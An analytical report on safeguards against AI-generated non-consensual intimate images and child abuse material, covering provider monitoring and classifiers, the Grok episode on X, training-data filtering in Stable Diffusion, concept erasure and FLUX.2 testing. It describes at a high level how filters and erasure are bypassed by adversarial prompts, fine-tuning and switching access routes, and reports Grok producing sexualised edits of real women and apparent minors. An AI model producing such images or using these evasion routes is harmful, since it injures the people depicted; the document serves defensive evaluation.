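The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers assess safeguards both individually and as a combined system. Testing them together matters because safeguards may fail on the same requests. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of forbidden images. If their misses are independent, 1% of the images get past both and Q is 299. If both miss the same images, 10% get through and Q is 29.

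Clymer and colleagues estimate risk from test results by first plotting how many harmful requests each red-team member fulfils against the time spent evading safeguards. They then estimate how much time real offenders would be willing to spend, and how much harm they would do with and without the model. The aim is to set thresholds for deciding whether to release a model and who may use it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025), which introduces this work by its staff and others.

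Testing continues after release because many more people are then looking for weaknesses and may share what they find. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer has a month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access if the estimated risk is about to cross the threshold. When they simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing, the risk took three months to reach that point with their example figures.

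The one-month grace period rests on the assumption that an offender needs at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm. This is true of NCII and CSAM, since a single image can harm the person it depicts, and an offender can share it minutes after the bypass. For these harms, the time to a first success is a better basis for a threshold than the time needed for a long series of requests. The approach fits a disinformation campaign better if the campaign needs a steady supply of new text.

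The remedies also require hosted access, so a developer that plans to publish the weights has to measure t1 before the release.

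## Hosted models: what control by the provider achieves

A company that hosts a model can act after a bypass has happened, and this is the main reason for thinking that hosted access is safer than open weights. The argument has four premises:

1. The provider can see misuse.
2. It can block the misuse.
3. It can repair a weakness for every user at once.
4. It chooses to do these things.

Hosting gives a company the means to see, block and repair. Whether it uses them is up to the company.

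OpenAI's handling of its image model DALL-E 2 in 2022 is an early case in which all four premises held, at least in principle. Verified email addresses tied requests to accounts that OpenAI could suspend, and the block on celebrities' names gave some protection against NCII, though only to famous people. Everyone used the same copy of the model, so each update reached every user. These measures show that a host was willing to use its powers, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, who list them, give no figures for how many forbidden images got through. Email addresses are also weak identification, since a suspended user can open another in minutes.

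### What a provider can see

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, but people read very few of these requests. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company uses hash matching to find known CSAM among uploads, a classifier from Thorn to look for new CSAM, and other classifiers to consider the context of a conversation. Human experts review only what a classifier has flagged, so misuse that no classifier recognises can go unnoticed. Monitoring has also revealed kinds of misuse that OpenAI describes as new, such as users uploading abuse images and asking for written descriptions of them. A provider would miss this if it watched only for requests to make pictures.

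A provider sees less of what each user does when people reach its model through a customer's app. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to attach a stable identifier to each user's requests, scrambled so that it does not reveal a name or email address. Without one, the provider cannot tell whether 30 requests came from one person or from 30 people, and it loses the account history that helps it recognise non-consensual intimate imagery. The identifier also lets the provider tell the developer which user to investigate.

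Companies other than the developer may also host a closed model. Anthropic uses hash matching on its own services, but says that partners who offer its models run their own screening. Two people using the same closed model may therefore face different monitoring, depending on where they bought access.

Providers report the CSAM they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). In a letter published by a US senator, OpenAI said that it sent 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024. Anthropic reported 859 images between April 2024 and March 2025. Neither figure measures how much forbidden material the models produced. Anthropic's figure includes only uploads that matched known CSAM, and OpenAI later said that it may report the same user or file more than once. A rise in reports could mean more abuse, more users or better detection. Account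 records also help providers trace influence operations, and some providers describe these operations in public reports.

### OpenAI's classifier

Few organisations can lawfully hold the material needed to train a classifier that detects new abuse images. OpenAI worked with NCMEC on the classifier it released in November 2026. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the partnership let OpenAI train and evaluate it on access-controlled data from past cases. The classifier estimates whether an image is abusive and gives a separate signal of whether AI may have made it. OpenAI says no other widely available classifier has such a signal, Newsroom America reports. The signal could help investigators decide whether there is a child to rescue.

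OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the classifier would reduce the number of flags by 48% with little change in how many abusive images were caught, a result Newsroom America also reports. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 300 were abusive, the classifier would flag 520 and still catch about 300. The proportion of correct flags would rise from 30% to 58%, which fits OpenAI's finding that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Reviewers would look at about 220 non-abusive images instead of 700.

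The comparison does not show how many abusive images both tools missed. To find out, OpenAI would have to check a sample of the images that neither tool flagged. Tests on labelled images do show misses, and they revealed the low detection rate for images tagged as showing Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently.

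The early testers' figures cannot be compared with one another. The 72% confirmation rate measures how often high-confidence flags are right, while the 90% detection rate measures how much of the material in drawings and animations the classifier catches. The share of flagged cases that led to a ban depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier.

The classifier is itself a hosted model, which OpenAI offers free through its API to organisations it approves. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST supplies free software for both tasks, so a small company can qualify, but someone running an image model at home would not. Restricting access also has a security purpose, because an offender with a private copy of the classifier could test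 images against it until one passed.

### From detection to a ban

OpenAI said in 2025 that it bans anyone who tries to generate or upload CSAM and reports them to NCMEC. In November 2026, it introduced a warning and a 24-hour pause for attempts to find abusive material.

When the offender uses a customer's app, OpenAI tells the developer and expects them to ban that person. OpenAI bans the developer only if a pattern of abuse persists. This avoids shutting down an app because of one user, but it makes the response depend on the developer. OpenAI acknowledges that some banned users open new accounts, and it has a team that looks for them.

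Providers can start blocking abuse before anyone uses a model. Runway, which hosts image and video models, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it screens its training data to exclude sexual content involving adults as well as minors. Excluding adult content limits the lawful sexual material that a model could combine with ordinary pictures of children.

### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X at the time. Users could reply to someone else's post on X and ask Grok to alter the picture in it, and Grok's public account would publish the result in the same conversation.

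In late December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let users edit any image on X with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, dates the surge in use to 29 December, shortly after the announcement. The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates it to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. Many users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually.

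Most requests for Grok to edit a picture seem to have come from someone other than the person depicted. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January that mentioned Grok. At least a quarter asked for an image. Almost all the posts were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the user had not written the original post. That percentage includes ordinary questions to the chatbot, so it does not prove who requested the edits.

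*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January the Grok account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot writes that account's posts, so this was a weaker commitment than a statement from the company. TechSpot (2026) quotes an X spokesperson saying that people using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it, a policy that punishes users after the model has made the image.

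X limited Grok's image creation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ). According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X said on 14 January that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. X also said that Grok would refuse to generate such images of real people in places where they are illegal.

### How many images, and of what

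Outsiders can rarely count a hosted model's outputs, but Grok's account published its images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images the account posted between 29 December and 8 January. Using AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, and from this estimated a total of about 3 million, or some 273,000 a day. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which suggests a total of about 23,000.

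Sampling error has little effect on the larger estimate. The standard error for a proportion p in a random sample of n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.65 and n = 20,000, the 95% margin is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. The estimate for children is proportionally less precise because it is based on only 101 images. Chance could have moved that count by 20 in either direction, so the 95% range is about 19,000 to 28,000 images.

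The classifier's mistakes create more uncertainty about the 3 million. Its accuracy, expressed as an F1 score, was 95%. If TP is the number of images it flags correctly, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The score does not separate false alarms from misses. If the classifier was equally accurate on this sample, the true total would be between about 2.7 million, if every mistake was a false alarm, and about 3.3 million, if every mistake was a miss. For the images of children, researchers checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18. This would remove many false alarms, but it could not find images of children that the AI-assisted search had missed.

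A larger problem is that the 3 million "sexualised" images are not a count of NCII, though the OECD's AI-written entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all of them as non-consensual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, pictures involving sexual fluids, and pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. Its researchers did not see the prompts or the original photographs, so a swimwear picture that a woman requested of herself, a picture of an invented woman in a bikini and a picture of a stranger undressed without her consent would all count in the same way.

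The 23,000 is not a count of CSAM either. A picture of a child in swimwear does not necessarily show sexually explicit conduct, and the researchers took steps to avoid viewing CSAM. Vergnolle (2026) nevertheless calls all 23,000 CSAM in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The estimates also leave out everything users made privately in Grok's app or on its website, so they are not totals for either kind of abuse.

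The New York Times arrived at a lower figure. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of Grok's images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The shorter period explains little of the gap, because 65% of 4.4 million is still about 2.9 million. Leaving out men and children explains more, because 81% of the people in minimal clothing in Bouchaud's sample appeared to be women, which would reduce the figure to roughly 2.3 million. The remaining difference of half a million probably reflects a stricter test of what is sexual, since Conger and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative.

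### The same host, two sets of safeguards

Of the 20,000 images that Bouchaud collected from late December and 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis. Google's Gemini model classified the images, and a manual check of 100 gave similar proportions. On 13 and 14 January, the figure on X was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

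A fall of that size within two weeks is good evidence that a host can change what a model produces for everyone, but it does not show which change was responsible. X announced its ban on undressing edits on 14 January, too late to explain most of the fall. The restriction to paying users came earlier, but it also changed who was making requests. Some users may have lost interest or stopped because of the public outcry, and xAI may have adjusted its filters without saying so.

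X's fix was also incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The improved safeguards did not remove images already on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on 15 January. Some images remained available at their direct URLs after X removed the posts.

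X's new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics and the magazine WIRED found that Grok could produce full nudity and sexual acts there, far more explicit than its images on X. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images and videos of people it suspected were minors, and it reported them to French regulators. The publication Indicator cites an Internet Watch Foundation finding that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, tested the app, the website and the X account with teenage test accounts. It found that the website did not check ages and the app relied on the age users gave.

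| Time | Grok's account on X | Grok's app and website |
|---|---|---|
| Late December | Anyone on X could request edits | Users could generate images privately |
| 8–9 January | Only paying users could create images | Restriction did not apply |
| 14 January | Ban on editing real people into revealing clothing | Ban did not apply |
| Mid-January tests | Below 10% of images showed minimal clothing | Full nudity and sexual acts still possible |
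| June | Noticeably fewer undressing images | Explicit images of real women still on public pages |

Outsiders cannot tell whether both routes used exactly the same weights, but xAI controlled both and could have applied the stricter rule to the app and website too. The two routes appear to offer almost the same level of access to the model, yet a user could avoid the stricter rule by switching to the app or website.

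### Whether the provider chooses to act

In June 2026, WIRED tried similar problematic prompts on other companies' chatbots, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them, while Gemini rejected one but produced an image for another. The test was small, but it suggests that xAI's results were avoidable for a hosted model.

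xAI had chosen to allow more sexual material than its competitors. It offered a "Spicy" mode, and Musk said that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as films with an R rating do. Such a rule requires the filter to distinguish imaginary adults from real ones, which is much harder than refusing all nudity. Vergnolle cites reporting, drawn from internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

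Stricter filters may also drive customers away. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) describes a report that sexual and other adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Most of that may be lawful, but a filter that reliably protected real people would probably block some lawful use by mistake. Weaker filters can be expensive too. In May, Musk's company SpaceX told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities linked to Grok.

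xAI did tighten its controls. Researchers told WIRED that filters added since January appeared to have reduced undressing images of real people, and users of deepfake forums complained about the restrictions. Yet WIRED also found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women on public Grok pages in June. They disappeared after WIRED asked the companies about them. xAI evidently had the power to remove this material, but had not used it until a journalist pointed to it.

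### What regulators have found

Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI had broken the country's private-sector privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards. xAI replied that it had since made technical changes and added proactive checks. The commissioner was not persuaded, because xAI had not shown that the safeguards worked. Researchers can count public posts on X but cannot inspect a host's filters or private output, so only the host can supply much of the evidence.

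The European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM a low risk on the grounds that X's controls were managing it. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so the law required X to include it. If platforms can leave such systems out of their reports, regulators may learn about a weak safeguard only after people have exploited it.

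Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes investigations by data-protection authorities in Ireland and Britain into whether Grok processed people's personal data lawfully. Using data-protection law avoids some of the difficulty of deciding which images are sexual enough to prohibit, because turning an identifiable person's photograph into a new image can itself require a legal basis.

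The European Commission's case was still open on 3 December 2026, the week a separate European ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. The British communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), published an update on its Grok investigation in October. In a class action filed in California in March, plaintiffs allege that users manipulated images of apparent minors. Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, reported in September that a survivor alleged that Grok had generated new illegal images from photographs of her. Musk denied knowing of any naked images of minors produced by Grok.

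### Fine-tuning services

xAI controlled the hosted versions of Grok that people used on X, in the app and on the website. A provider that offers fine-tuning gives up part of that control, because customers' training can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes even when the examples look harmless. But the model stays on the provider's computers, and so do the separate filters that check requests and outputs. Training the model does not change those filters.

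Suppose a model refuses 90% of forbidden requests, and an output filter catches 95% of the forbidden images it does make. One request in 200 succeeds, so Q, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success, is 598. If a customer fine-tunes the model to stop refusing, one request in 20 succeeds and Q falls to 59, but the provider can still monitor those requests. With a downloaded copy, the same person could remove the filter too, and nearly every request would succeed.

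The loss of refusals also makes the filter catch images more often, which the provider can notice. Before the training, the filter in this example catches an image after 9.5% of forbidden requests, because the model refuses most of them. After the training, the figure is 95%. If one customer's model suddenly sets off the filter ten times as often, the provider has a reason to examine it. This works less well for NCII, because a filter that cannot judge consent may miss many of the images.

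Training examples can supply some of the missing evidence. If a customer uploads 20 photographs of one woman to train an image model, the provider can ask, before the model produces anything, who she is and whether she agreed. Microsoft also checks training data and finished models before deployment, but for harmful content rather than consent.

Fine-tuned models take more work to repair than a standard model. An improved filter protects every customer's version at once, but better refusal training doesn't reach existing versions, because each was built on an older copy of the base model. The provider has to retrain those versions or withdraw them, which may interrupt honest customers' products. Because no customer has the weights, the provider can withdraw a version completely.

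## Open-weight models: safeguards built into the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot make users keep a filter on it, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), which proposes one such protection against sexual images, divides existing defences into filtering and mitigation. Filtering screens requests or finished images without changing the image generator, while mitigation retrains the generator so that it is less able to produce the unwanted images.

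### Stable Diffusion 1.x

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a removable filter, all of which were separate from the weights. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that these measures were no substantial barrier to misuse. Researchers found prompts that got past the filter even when it was on. The licence set rules for people whom Stability AI could not see or identify. The company did not report checking before the release whether the model could produce NCII.

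A licence is almost impossible to enforce against someone running the model on a home computer, but easier to enforce against a business that builds an app on it, because a business usually has a name, a bank account and a web host.

The model itself could still generate the images that the filter was meant to block. Stability AI had trained the 1.x models on LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images from the web that included pornography. In December 2023, researchers found CSAM in the collection as well. LAION, the organisation that compiled it, published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this did not change the models already trained on the original, which people still use.

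Early misuse of Stable Diffusion mostly targeted celebrities. In September 2022, a month after the model's release, researchers published a technique for training a diffusion model to depict a particular person from a few photographs. Anyone with pictures on social media then became a possible target, and Stability AI could not patch the copies already in use.

### Leaving adult content out of the training data

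Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, using training data from the same collection but first removing adult content with an automated filter. The same developer released the two generations within three months, so comparing them offers a rare chance to see how filtering training data affects misuse. Kamachee and colleagues counted the derivative models on a large model-sharing platform and separated those tagged as sexual from the rest. They also counted derivatives of SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. The last row of the table is derived from the two rows above it.

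| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content in training data | Included | Filtered | Not disclosed |
| Sexual derivative models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Ratio of sexual to other derivatives | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other derivative models | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 28,000 |

Stable Diffusion 1.x has about 199 times as many sexual derivatives as 2.x. The number of sexual derivatives is the number of other derivatives multiplied by the ratio, so the gap can be split into two factors:

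199 ≈ 81 × 2.45

People made about 81 times as many non-sexual derivatives of 1.x as of 2.x, which reflects its greater overall popularity. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual derivatives was also 2.45 times as high for 1.x. If 2.x had attracted 76,000 non-sexual derivatives and kept its ratio of 0.20, it would have had about 15,000 sexual ones, far more than its actual 186 but well below the 37,075 for 1.x.

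The filter may have contributed to 2.0's low popularity. Kamachee and colleagues cite users who wrote that people abandoned 2.0 because it could not produce sexual content, and people who leave a model also stop building harmless projects on it. But users also complained that 2.0 was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. It had a higher resolution and a different text encoder, the component that turns the words of a request into numbers. Adapters made for 1.x did not work with 2.0, so anyone who switched had to give up the ones others had already built. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the architecture and the community's preferences may have contributed.

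If the filter caused the whole change in the ratio but none of the change in popularity, it cut the number of sexual derivatives by a factor of about 2.5. If it caused both changes, it cut the number by a factor of about 200. The counts alone are not enough to determine where the true factor lies between these two figures.

SDXL looks like a useful third case because sexual derivatives returned in large numbers. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI resumed training on adult content after the backlash against 2.0. SDXL's technical report does not confirm this, and the return may also reflect SDXL being a better model than its predecessors. Searches for sexual images on the same platform showed a similar pattern, with more than 179,000 results for 1.x, 128 for 2.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL. All these figures cover sexual content in general, including lawful pictures of invented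 adults, so they indicate how useful a model is for making NCII but do not measure how much NCII was made.

A developer's claim to have filtered its training data does not guarantee that a model will be hard to use for sexual content. Alibaba wrote in one sentence of its technical report on the Wan video models that it had scored all its training data for sexual content and filtered it accordingly, yet the models became a leading base for sexual videos. The filtering threshold may have been too loose, or users may have trained the missing material back in. Alibaba published no details of the filtering and did not answer when Kamachee and colleagues asked for them.

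A strict threshold need not remove much training data. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) filtered a curated part of LAION's collection to train a fast image model without sexual images. It used a limit it describes as conservative, and more than 90% of the images passed.

### Leaving out children

A model must learn about both children and sexual content before it can combine them, so a developer could remove pictures of children from the training data instead. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend doing this whenever a training set also contains adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Redmiles and Troncoso were the first to assess whether it works.

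Researchers trained image models from scratch on two public collections of captioned pictures, one of 2.3 million and one of 34.3 million. For each collection, they trained one model on everything and another on what remained after an automated detector had removed pictures of children. The architecture, settings and data order were the same, so any difference between the two models came from the filtering. This is a much cleaner comparison than the one between Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x. Because nobody may lawfully test for CSAM itself, the researchers asked the models for a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for sexual conduct. Human raters then judged whether the pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

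The filters missed many pictures of children. The best detector misses about 6% of them and left an estimated 9,800 in the smaller collection. It was too slow and expensive for the larger collection, so the researchers used one that found 87% and left about 519,000 in. Both detectors also removed many pictures without children, and the collections shrank by more than a quarter. At the same detection rates, a company that trains on billions of images would miss millions of pictures of children unless it paid people to look at every image.

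The filtered models were only slightly harder to misuse than the unfiltered ones. In the security game described earlier, an attacker needed between 7 and 12 queries (Q) for a 95% chance of getting at least one picture of a child with glasses, which means 22% to 39% of attempts worked. The attacker needed fewer attempts with the model trained on the larger collection, which suggests that filtering may be less effective for commercial models, whose training sets are larger still.

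Fine-tuning removed most of the limited protection that filtering provided. Redmiles and Troncoso briefly retrained the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children that were not selected for glasses. Afterwards, one model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no extra attempts. In the real case, too, an offender would not need abuse images for this step, because lawful photographs could restore the missing half of the combination.

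The filter had a larger effect on how old the children looked. Among the pictures that raters accepted as showing a child with glasses, the average apparent age was about seven and a half for the unfiltered models and about 15 for the filtered ones. Fine-tuning lowered the filtered models' average to 11 with one collection and 10 with the other. The filtered models probably had too few examples of young children, so their output drew on what they had learned about adults. A sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM, so this shift would not make the output lawful. It could also make the output harder to detect, since classifiers are least reliable for people close to 18.

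Redmiles and Troncoso also adapted models to depict three specific child actors who had become famous too recently to be in the training data. Raters saw no significant difference between the filtered and unfiltered models, either in whether the picture showed a child with glasses or in whether it showed the right child. This part of the experiment was small, with ten pictures per child from each model and five raters from the research team, but it is the part that most resembles the abuse of known victims.

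#### A perfect filter

To find out what a filter with perfect detection could achieve, Redmiles and Troncoso tested a concept that was certainly absent from the model's training data. They chose a Pokémon character that appeared in November 2022, after Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion 1.4. None of their requests produced the character, even when they described it in detail.

They then fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, and 87 of 100 new images showed it wearing glasses, a combination that was not in the training images. The character's name contains the Spanish word for a small cat, which might have helped, so the researchers repeated the test with the letters shuffled. After somewhat more extensive retraining, the result was 85 out of 100. Only one researcher counted the images, and results for a cartoon cat may not carry over to photographs of children. Still, perfect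 filtering in this test stopped people from obtaining the concept by prompting, but not by retraining the model.

#### Side effects

Removing children from the training data also changed pictures unrelated to abuse. The filtered models drew mothers as older women. Those trained on the larger collection had more trouble with playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures contained children and had been removed. They also often produced painting-like images when asked for a woman or a mother. The researchers tried a detector with fewer false alarms, which fixed some of these problems but caused new ones on the other collection.

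A developer could go further and filter all images of people out of the training data. The makers of GLIDE, an earlier image model, did this and then could not get it to produce a person. Redmiles and Troncoso accept that this is sufficient against people who only send requests, but a model that cannot produce people is far less general than any that companies now sell or publish.

Filtering children does nothing to protect adults from NCII, whereas filtering adult content bears on both harms.

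### Capability and convenience

The two bodies of evidence seem to conflict. In the experiment, getting around filtering took a few extra attempts and a short round of retraining. On the model-sharing platform, however, a filtered model had almost no sexual derivatives.

Redmiles and Troncoso measured capability, meaning what a determined person can get out of a model, whereas the counts of derivatives reflect convenience, meaning what many people found worth the trouble. Stable Diffusion 2.x fits this reading. Other researchers later showed that it could still generate sexually explicit pictures, so the filter had not removed the capability, but most people who wanted such pictures did not use it.

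If 1,000 people would misuse a model when it takes ten minutes, but only 20 of them would spend a day retraining it, a filter that adds a day's work stops 980. If one of the 20 then publishes a derivative model, the other 980 can misuse that one in ten minutes. How long the filter helps therefore depends on how soon someone shares a good derivative and whether platforms host it.

Anyone could download the 186 sexual derivatives of Stable Diffusion 2.x, but the model stayed unpopular. The most plausible reason is that 1.x was also free, worked better for making sexual images and already had tens of thousands of sexual derivatives. The filter on 2.x may have sent people back to the older model without stopping them from making anything. The comparison cannot show what they would have done if 1.x had never existed.

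Kamachee and colleagues call the pessimistic conclusion the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. Many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, so small obstacles may deter a good number of them. Kamachee and colleagues point to online piracy, where removing links to pirated content from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though the pirated copies remained available. The first widely used models also shape what communities expect and build, as 1.x did. Their reasoning is convincing for casual misuse but less so for CSAM, because offenders are so persistent.

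### Suppressing a concept after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers also look for ways to remove an ability from a finished model. Researchers call this concept erasure or machine unlearning.

Erasure methods alter a diffusion model's predictions of the noise that it should remove at each step. Let e₀ be the original model's prediction when the request is empty, and e_c its prediction when the request names the unwanted concept. The difference, e_c − e₀, is the direction in which the concept pulls the picture. A common approach trains the model to answer requests for the concept with

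e₀ − λ(e_c − e₀)

where λ sets the strength. If the prediction for one point of the image is 0.40 with an empty request and 0.50 with the concept, then with λ = 1 the new target is 0.30. The model learns to move away from the concept whenever someone asks for it. Other methods weaken the parts of the model that connect words to regions of the picture, or alter the text encoder so that a sexual request reaches the image generator as a harmless one.

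All of these can leave the underlying visual ability in place. *VisualErase* (2026) describes how attacks on erased models progressed from searching for unusual wordings, to adjusting the numbers the encoder produces from words, to methods that recover the concept without any text. Many erasure methods had removed only the link between the words and the image. That may stop a person who can only type requests, but someone with the weights can intervene in other parts of the model.

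Erasing a concept from a model also damages related abilities. According to *HOSE* (2026), diffusion models store concepts in a highly entangled form, so changing one disturbs others, and most existing methods leave visible artefacts or distortions. A gentler change preserves image quality but leaves traces that an attacker can use to rebuild the concept. *AEGIS* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between robustness and retention, and finds that earlier work usually improved one while worsening the other. It proposes a way to improve both. Several papers a year do the same, and each tests its method against the attacks known at the time.

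### Whether suppression survives retraining

Someone can undo a safeguard without meaning to. People routinely fine-tune image models to draw a pet, a product or a style. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested how this harmless training affects a concept that has been erased from a model. They suppressed nudity in a Stable Diffusion model with seven methods, then fine-tuned each version on a few photographs of one dog.

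The table gives violation rates before and after the dog pictures. The ordinary requests came from existing test sets, and the optimised ones came from software that searched for wordings that defeat the safeguard.

| Method | Ordinary requests: before | After | Optimised requests: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older methods | 28–52% | 50–83% | 76–94% | 89–95% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 12% | 77% |
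| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 38% | 38% |
| SHACE, the new method | 2% | 6% | 14% | 26% |

A model treated with Co-Erasing would have seemed one of the two safest in the group at release. If every ordinary request had the same chance of success, its Q would be 149. Q would fall to 9 if a user then taught the model to draw a dog. The user would need no bad intent and might not notice the change. A developer who tests only the published model cannot tell whether its safeguards will survive this kind of further training.

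The absolute rates call for some caution because Li and colleagues counted a picture as a failure if a detector found any of nine kinds of exposure, including bare feet, armpits and bellies. Some of the "violations" in the table would therefore not be explicit nudity. *Haste Makes Waste?* uses the same detector but counts only five kinds, all explicit nudity. The before-and-after comparison is more reliable because both rates come from the same detector.

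The new method, SHACE, erases a concept without altering the 30 attention heads that change least when people fine-tune the model for ordinary purposes. Attention heads are the small units in which a model relates parts of the request to parts of the picture. When a model with an erased concept is trained further, the outputs of the stable heads end up closest to those of the original model, so later training tends to undo any erasure stored in them.

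The results support the practical advice more than the theory. When Li and colleagues erased the concept of a gun without protecting any heads, the violation rate on ordinary requests rose from zero to 34% after fine-tuning on dog pictures. It rose to 6% when they protected the 30 most stable heads, but to only 4% when they protected either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable. Protecting the most stable heads worked better only against optimised requests, where the rate after fine-tuning was 16%, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable. Much of the benefit seems to come from confining the erasure to part of the model, regardless of which part.

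This evidence does not cover people who deliberately try to restore the erased concept, since the dog pictures were unrelated to nudity. Li and colleagues state that no method of this type, including SHACE, is generally guaranteed to withstand training on the erased concept itself. Some methods are designed to resist such training. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Abdalla and colleagues that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content while the model could still learn from harmless images. At the speed of Redmiles and Troncoso's fine-tuning, 2,500 steps would take about eight minutes. This is only a rough conversion because methods and hardware differ, but it is far short of the standard set out earlier, that retraining should take about as much work as training from scratch.

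### The evaluation of FLUX.2

Most research on erasure uses small, old models, but *Capable, Open, and Safe* (February 2026) covers current ones from a commercial developer. In it, Black Forest Labs, founded by researchers who had worked on Stable Diffusion, reports how it prepared five open-weight models in its FLUX.2 family of image models.

The company removed pornography and other nude imagery from the training data and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to filter out known CSAM. After the main training, it fine-tuned the models several times to suppress NCII and CSAM, both in images generated from text and in edits of uploaded photographs. It supplies filters with the weights and sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models.

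Black Forest Labs had an outside company, Cinder, test the models at early, intermediate and final stages of development. Some of the roughly 3,800 prompts asked for forbidden images outright. Others disguised the request, assembled it from harmless parts or asked the model to alter a photograph. Human labellers judged the results. The final models produced 77% to 98% fewer violations than the earlier versions, and less than a tenth as many as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The smallest FLUX.2 models, which people are most likely to run at home, did best.

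These are the strongest published figures for safeguards built into the weights of a current image model. They show that an open model can be competitive while complying less readily with harmful requests than its rivals do, which makes it harder for the rivals' developers to claim that nothing can be done.

Black Forest Labs published violation rates only relative to the worst model in the comparison, so the models' absolute safety is less clear. If an early version had failed half of the tests, a 98% reduction would bring the violation rate to 1% and Q to 299, while a 77% reduction would leave a rate of 11.5% and a Q of 25. If the early version had failed only 5% of the tests, the same reductions would give a Q of 2,995 and 259, respectively.

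The comparison with rivals also favours Black Forest Labs, which paid for it and used results from early stages to improve its models' fine-tuning. The rival models had no such preparation. Another tester using new prompts might find a smaller gap, though a tenfold lead would probably not disappear. The 77% to 98% range measures changes after the main training, so it doesn't show how much the filtered data contributed.

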